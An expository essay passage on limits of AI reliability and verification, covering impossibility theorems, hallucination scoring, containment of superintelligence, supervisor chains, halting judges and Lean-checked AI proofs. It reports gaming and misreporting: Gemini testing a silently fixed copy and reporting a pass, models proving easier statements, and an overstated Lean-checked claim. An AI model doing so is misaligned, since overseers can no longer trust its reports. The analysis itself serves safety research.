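The fifth part needs its time limit because no program can determine in advance which questions are hopeless and which it could answer with a little more time. The AI therefore has to try for a while and then give up. Its "I don't know" is like the "does not halt" displayed by the revising machine that Putnam and Gold described, because the AI may replace it with an answer if given more time. Once the AI gives an answer, it never changes it.

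Bastounis and colleagues call an AI that is never wrong "trustworthy", and they describe the AI in the fifth part as "fallible yet trustworthy". They therefore count abstention as a form of fallibility, so their headline claim means that an AI which reasons consistently must sometimes be wrong or sometimes abstain. Readers who take "fallibility" to mean "making mistakes" will infer a much stronger claim, which the fifth part contradicts.

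### Passing every Turing test, at any length

To apply the paradox to every AGI, Bastounis and colleagues use the Turing test, in which an interrogator questions a hidden human and a hidden machine in writing and tries to tell which is which. They assume that an AGI passes every version of the test and that passing requires consistent reasoning. They suggest that the interrogator could instruct both contestants to reason consistently.

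A human who follows that instruction will still fail sometimes. She would give up on a question that contains billions of characters of code, and a machine that imitated her would give up too. Bastounis and colleagues themselves write that people deal with the paradox by saying "I don't know." The test therefore gives a machine no reason to answer every question, and the second part applies only to a machine that must.

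The argument also requires an AGI to accept questions of any length, because under any fixed limit there are only finitely many questions, and some program could store the right answers to them all. The example given in support is a question asking for the last digit of a string such as 00…01. A person with a scrollbar can answer however long the string is, so a machine that refused long questions could be told apart from a person. But the person succeeds by skipping almost the whole string, which nobody could do with a question in which the details of the code matter.

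Bastounis and colleagues estimate that a human can read only a few gigabytes, whereas a large language model can take up hundreds. The failures that the theorem guarantees for such a model may therefore lie in questions too long for any person to read. They reply that the question has to include only the part of the AI's code that handles arithmetic, which is typically tiny. That would work for an AI that hands its arithmetic to a small separate program, but it is much less clear that it would work for a neural network, which has no separate arithmetic code to copy. They also show chatbots from 2024 solving one dosage problem and failing on another, but ordinary weakness at arithmetic could explain those failures.

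### Whether language models have to hallucinate

A language model hallucinates when it produces a plausible falsehood. In 2024 Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli argued that this is inevitable. Karpowicz summarises their argument in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025). They represent the truth as a computable function that gives the right output for each input, and they count any mismatch between the model and that function as a hallucination. No model can learn every computable function, so every model hallucinates on some of them.

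This theorem is weaker than it sounds, because it shows only that no single method of learning suits every possible truth. If the truth is a computable function, some program reproduces it exactly. The definition also leaves no room for abstention, because "I don't know" doesn't match the right output. Karpowicz notes that Suzuki and colleagues later showed that enough good training data can make hallucinations statistically negligible. His own theorem is conditional and concerns a model that ends up more confident than its components justify, which can happen even when the answer is true.

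In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out that a model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors. But they prove that errors are to be expected at the stage of training where a model has only learned to imitate a large body of text. Such a model, called a base model, will produce errors at a rate of at least roughly twice the rate at which it misclassifies statements as valid or invalid. Birthdays, for example, follow no pattern, so if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

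Later training could teach the model to abstain instead, but most benchmarks discourage this by giving one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". On a multiple-choice question with four options, a blind guess earns a quarter of a point on average, so guessing always beats abstaining. If benchmarks deducted a point for a wrong answer, answering would raise a model's expected score only when it was more than 50% likely to be right. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the paper, rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, because models can abstain. It adds that abstaining may be easier for a small model. For example, a model that has learned no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while one that has learned a little has to judge whether it knows enough to answer.

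### Whether more capable models are less reliable

Answering this from data requires separate counts of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. The website Live in the Future gives figures for GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from April 2026 that newer models have since overtaken. On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from the firm Artificial Analysis, GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions correctly, a record at the time. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it did not answer correctly, was nearly 90%. Out of every 100 questions, it therefore got 57 right and about 38 wrong, and abstained on about five.

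Whether this makes GPT-5.5 unreliable depends on the measure. An imaginary weaker model that gets 30 questions right and 35 wrong, and abstains on 35, has a hallucination rate of only 50%, much lower than GPT-5.5's. But more than half of the answers it gives are wrong, against about 40% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 is therefore safer for a user who acts on every answer, while the weaker model is better for one who wants a warning when the model has no good answer.

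Ravikumar (2026) collects further evidence in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*. Jackson and colleagues (2025) scored 36 models on an index that adds a point for each right answer, subtracts a point for each wrong one, and gives zero for an abstention. Only three models scored above zero, so the other 33 gave at least as many wrong answers as right ones. GPT-5.5 would score about 19 out of 100 by the same arithmetic, so a model can have a high hallucination rate and still give more right answers than wrong ones.

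Training models to reason seems to make them abstain less. Ravikumar reports that Kirichenko and colleagues found abstention got 24% worse on average after such training, though they averaged only two pairs of models. Yin and colleagues found that training on school mathematics made models more likely to call software tools that were not available, and that one remedy worked only by making the models less useful. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2026), Mei, Zhang and colleagues describe reasoning models as setting benchmark records but being prone to confident wrong answers.

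More capable models give more right answers, but some of them also guess more when they should abstain. The most likely cause is how developers train and score them, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature*. People can change a scoring rule, and Kalai and colleagues have urged them to do so, although Live in the Future takes their article to show that the result for GPT-5.5 was "structurally inevitable".

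None of these measurements could confirm or refute the theorems. Panigrahy and Sharan's main theorem is about systems that are never wrong, and every model tested is often wrong. Ravikumar, who uses the consistent reasoning paradox to argue for better benchmarks, concedes that current models do not strictly belong to the class of systems the paradox covers. The errors are also not the kind the theorems concern, since a model that invents a birthday has failed on a question that a reference book could settle. Even a perfect score would not refute the theorems, because a benchmark contains finitely many questions and the theorems guarantee only that a troublesome question exists, not that the benchmark includes it.

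## Whether the claim counts against formal verification of AI

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program or system meets a precisely stated requirement. Derek Jones warned a system safety mailing list that language models write faulty proofs as well as faulty programs. The software engineer Martyn Thomas (2026) replied on 14 January 2026, in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, by quoting Turing's sentence from the 1947 lecture.

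Jones was most worried that a model would replace the statement it should prove with an easier one, without showing that the two are equivalent. A proof checker, a program that tests whether each step of a proof follows the rules, would accept the result because it is a valid proof of the easier statement.

Jones took the complaint from *Lies, Damned Lies, and Proofs*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Its writers had given an early version of Google's Gemini model a sorting program with a deliberate mistake and asked for a test of the program. Gemini corrected the mistake in its own copy, tested the copy, and reported a pass. The writers still work on verification, and they think it needs better ways of stating requirements and better-protected proof checkers.

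Thomas also quotes Turing's next sentence, about machines that make no pretence at infallibility, so he does not treat the remark as ruling out reliable machines. He uses it to ask whether human intelligence needs a random element that can also cause errors, although the 1947 passage does not mention randomness. The quotation is a fair reminder that anyone looking for new proofs will make mistakes, but it does not explain Jones's example. Turing's theorems concern a machine that has to decide every formula. A machine asked for a proof can always reply that it has not found one, so no theorem forces it to prove something else.

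### Rice's theorem and the limits of a verifier

Turing's 1947 sentence is about a machine that answers questions. People who argue against verifying AI apply a similar limit to the verifier, usually starting from a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It covers any property that depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, as long as some programs have it and others don't. Rice proved that no program can correctly tell, for every program, whether it has such a property. For example, the theorem covers "never outputs a password" but not "has at most 100 lines", which concerns the program's text and is easy for a computer to check.

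*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) uses the halting problem to conclude that no algorithm can guarantee the containment of a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more intelligent than any human. The proof assumes a checker that can tell, for every program, whether running it would harm people. For any program T that has no contact with the outside world, one can write a new program that runs T and then, if T ever stops, does something harmful. The new program harms people exactly when T stops, so the checker could tell whether any such T stops, which would solve the halting problem and is therefore impossible.

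Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, takes this argument further. His first result is that no verifier of highly capable AI systems can be "infallible" (here, never wrong), always answer, and work quickly at the same time. This resembles Turing's 1947 sentence, though he does not quote it. He grants that an exhaustive search can settle the question for one fixed, finite system, but notes that the search may take hopelessly long, as it would for chess.

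He then considers AI that rewrites itself, using a rule that turns each version of a program into the next. He proves, under certain conditions, that no algorithm can tell for every program whether the next rewrite will make it start or stop meeting a given safety requirement. This result applies Rice's theorem again, this time to the effect of the rewrite. He infers that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing.

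That inference is mistaken, as a small example shows. Suppose a program must always answer and never output 10, and each rewrite adds 2 to every output. This rule meets the conditions of his theorem. A program that always outputs 8, for instance, is safe now and unsafe after one rewrite. But suppose we start with a program that always outputs 1. Its successors output 3, 5, 7 and so on, so its behaviour never stops changing. Since these numbers are all odd, we can prove that none of them will be 10. The theorem rules out a method that works for every starting program, but we needed a proof for only one.

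Gumbau Mezquita also considers having a second AI supervise the first, a third supervise the second, and so on. A supervisor weaker than the AI below it sees only part of that AI's behaviour and can miss a violation elsewhere, while one strong enough to see everything is itself a self-modifying AI that needs supervision. Adding more supervisors still leaves the top one uncertified.

This is a good objection to a tower of AI systems that rely on one another's judgement, but it assumes that a weak supervisor can only watch what the AI does on a limited set of inputs. A supervisor can also check a proof about the AI's code, and a single proof can cover infinitely many inputs, as the one about odd numbers does. Checking a proof takes much less ability than finding one, and a proof checker doesn't need to rewrite itself. Gumbau Mezquita discusses a scheme of this kind, called proof-carrying code,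 in which the AI must supply a proof of safety before it acts. He says the drawback is that the AI cannot take safe actions whose proofs are too complex. This is a form of abstention, which people who care about safety may gladly accept.

### From every system to one system

Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, points out that Rice's theorem leaves open whether someone can verify a particular program. Alfonseca and colleagues say the same about the halting problem. But they argue that formal verification, which works for restricted programs such as train schedulers, is no use for a superintelligence, because a superintelligence is written in a language that can express any computation and takes the state of the world as its input. Using such a language doesn't rule out verification, since a program that prints "hello" and stops is easy to verify in any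 language. The input is a more serious difficulty, but it doesn't come from Rice's theorem.

They also say that the best we can hope for is a small error rate in judging which machines are harmful. The theorem allows another option, a checker that is never wrong but sometimes returns "don't know". Engineers could then run only the systems that the checker passes. They would reject some safe systems, but they need only one good design that passes.

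Fox's second argument is weaker. He suggests that a moral machine must also be reasonably fast, since a driverless bus heading for a cliff may have only a second to choose its path. Speed depends on how a program works as well as on what it outputs, so Rice's theorem does not cover it. Fox concludes that Alfonseca and colleagues have not shown traits such as intelligence and containment to be undecidable, though he suspects that containment is. His logic is right, but it gives a verifier little help, because a property that Rice's theorem does not cover can still be undecidable. For example, a program could run another program, T, for as many steps as its input has characters, and then waste an enormous amount of time if T has stopped. This program is fast on every input exactly when T never stops, so no checker can tell, for every program, whether it is always fast.

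In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), Melo, Máximo and colleagues accept that nobody can verify an arbitrary AI and propose building systems that are easy to verify. A standard neural network performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and other simple operations, so it always stops. In principle, engineers could test it on every possible input, but an input of only 300 bits has more possible values than there are atoms in the observable universe.

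Melo and colleagues therefore add a "judge", a program that always stops and decides whether an output is acceptable. If the judge rejects the network's output, the system gives a default output that the judge accepts, so the system never gives an output that the judge would reject. The proof is one line long and does not depend on what the network has learned, so it holds however intelligent the network is.

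Gumbau Mezquita replies that this only moves the difficulty, since a self-modifying AI might turn into any of infinitely many finite machines, and no algorithm can certify a property for all of them. This objection applies only if the AI can rewrite or bypass the judge, because otherwise the guarantee survives any change to the network. The real difficulty, as Melo and colleagues themselves point out, is that somebody has to write a judge that recognises harmful outputs.

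### The verification programme and the physical world

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argue in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that mathematical proof is the only reliable way to control an AI more intelligent than its makers, because even a superintelligence cannot do what is provably impossible. In their scheme, powerful chips would run only programs that come with a proof that they comply with agreed rules, and drones and DNA synthesis machines would require proofs as well. Nobody would have to trust the AI that found a proof, since anyone could check the proof.

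David Dalrymple and colleagues describe a general version of formal verification for AI in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their approach needs a mathematical model of how the AI affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the model. The guarantee may be probabilistic, such as a limit on the risk that a given DNA sequence has harmful uses.

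Undecidability is a minor problem for this programme, because designers can avoid systems they can't verify. For example, they can give a search of unpredictable length a time limit and a safe fallback. Some safety properties do lack a proof on a machine with unlimited memory, because some programs run forever although no proof from the chosen axioms shows it. If the machine's memory is finite, a proof exists but may be far too long to write down. Some defenders therefore go too far when they argue from Gödel's completeness theorem, a different result from his incompleteness theorem, that every safety property a system has must have a proof.

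The amount of work a proof takes is a bigger problem. A formal-methods researcher writes in *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety* that attempts to prove things about the learned network itself are a "nonstarter". In one project on a toy problem in a toy network, the work needed for a proof grew almost as fast as the cube of the network's width. Proofs about the ordinary software around a network are more promising.

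The most serious objection is that a proof applies to a model of the world, and the model may be wrong. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool to look for errors in the design of one of its systems. This gave them no guarantee about the descent, and could not even rule out a defective transistor. A proof that a new DNA sequence is harmless would need a model of what the sequence does inside a human body. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of one exceptionally simple cell, but a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Critics expect science of this kind to give estimates of risk, which fall well short of guarantees.

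The same problem arises inside a computer. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Proofs* mentions Rowhammer, an attack that repeatedly accesses one row of a memory chip until bits in neighbouring rows change. A proof that assumes memory keeps its contents offers no protection against the attack. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds describes a series of gaps between the properties people want, the specification, the program that implements it, and reality. A proof can show that the program meets the specification, but not that either matches reality.

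This objection does not depend on Gödel or Turing, so the 1947 sentence adds nothing to it. If we had a device that correctly answered every halting question, we could find out whether a program would ever produce an output that our model classes as harmful, but we would still not know whether the model was right about viruses.

The objection also affects some requirements much more than others. Proving that a synthesis machine refuses every sequence on a list of known pathogens requires no model of the human body, but such a machine offers no protection against a pathogen missing from the list.

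### A fallible prover and a proof checker

Turing wrote to Max Newman in about 1940, in a letter Copeland quotes, that people arrive at a proof by "hitting on one" and then checking it. Newman had suggested that formal logic was about finding proofs that a machine could check. Turing agreed about the checking but doubted that one machine would be enough. Since no single system covers every method of proof, he thought "not one but many methods of checking up are needed".

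Mathematicians and AI companies now divide the work much as Newman suggested. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic published a proof of VP ≠ VNP, which Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979. Faisal (2026) reports in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* that Anthropic's model Claude found the proof, wrote a 70-page paper and translated the argument into about 73,000 lines for the proof checker Lean.

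The conjecture concerns the determinant and the permanent, which are both calculated from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger grids, both use products that take one number from each row and column. The permanent adds all of these products, while the determinant subtracts half of them. There is a fast method for calculating determinants, but Valiant conjectured that there is none for permanents, so that the number of additions and multiplications needed eventually outgrows every fixed power of the grid's size.

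Claude could safely make mistakes while looking for the proof, because Lean rejects any proof with an invalid step. If Lean works correctly, a system that publishes only what Lean accepts is never wrong about whether a formal statement follows from the axioms. It gives no answer when the prover finds no proof, and by Gödel's theorem this must happen for some true statements. The checker does not limit how inventive the prover can be. In this arrangement, Turing's "occasional wrong answers" occur during the search and never reach the user.

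Lean guarantees only that the formal statement follows from the axioms. It doesn't check whether that statement is the one in the paper, as 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026) points out, so a changed definition or an extra assumption could go undetected. Such details matter for VP ≠ VNP. The paper covers every field, meaning every number system with the usual rules for adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing. In some fields 1 + 1 = 0, which makes adding a number the same as subtracting it. The permanent then equals the determinant and is easy to compute, so a proof for these fields has to use a different formula. Somebody has to read the Lean statement to check which formula and fields it covers.

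A mismatch of this kind had occurred a month earlier. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that their models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain logic puzzles take to solve. According to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), the theorem that OpenAI had checked in Lean was weaker than the one it announced. The Lean check was correct, but the announcement overstated what had been checked, which is close to what Jones had complained about in January.

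The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows how people can close this gap. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude and released it on 20 November 2026. It ran to 17 million lines of Lean and came without a paper (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*). Lean's shared library, Mathlib, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had examined. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers put this statement in a separate file and used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement.

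They also had to rule out hidden assumptions and faults in the checker. An AI can make a proof easier by adding an axiom, and proof checkers have bugs. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Proofs* counts 83 reports, nine of them still open, of ways to prove a falsehood in the checker Agda. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that Alpöge's theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms and that independently written checkers accept the proof, so nobody had to read its 17 million lines.

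Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, recommends the same division of labour for overseeing AI: "Let the verifier check the answer; let the human check the question." Checking the question was relatively easy for the Riemann hypothesis, which has had an agreed meaning since 1859. It is much harder for a requirement such as "this AI will not harm anyone", which nobody yet knows how to state precisely.
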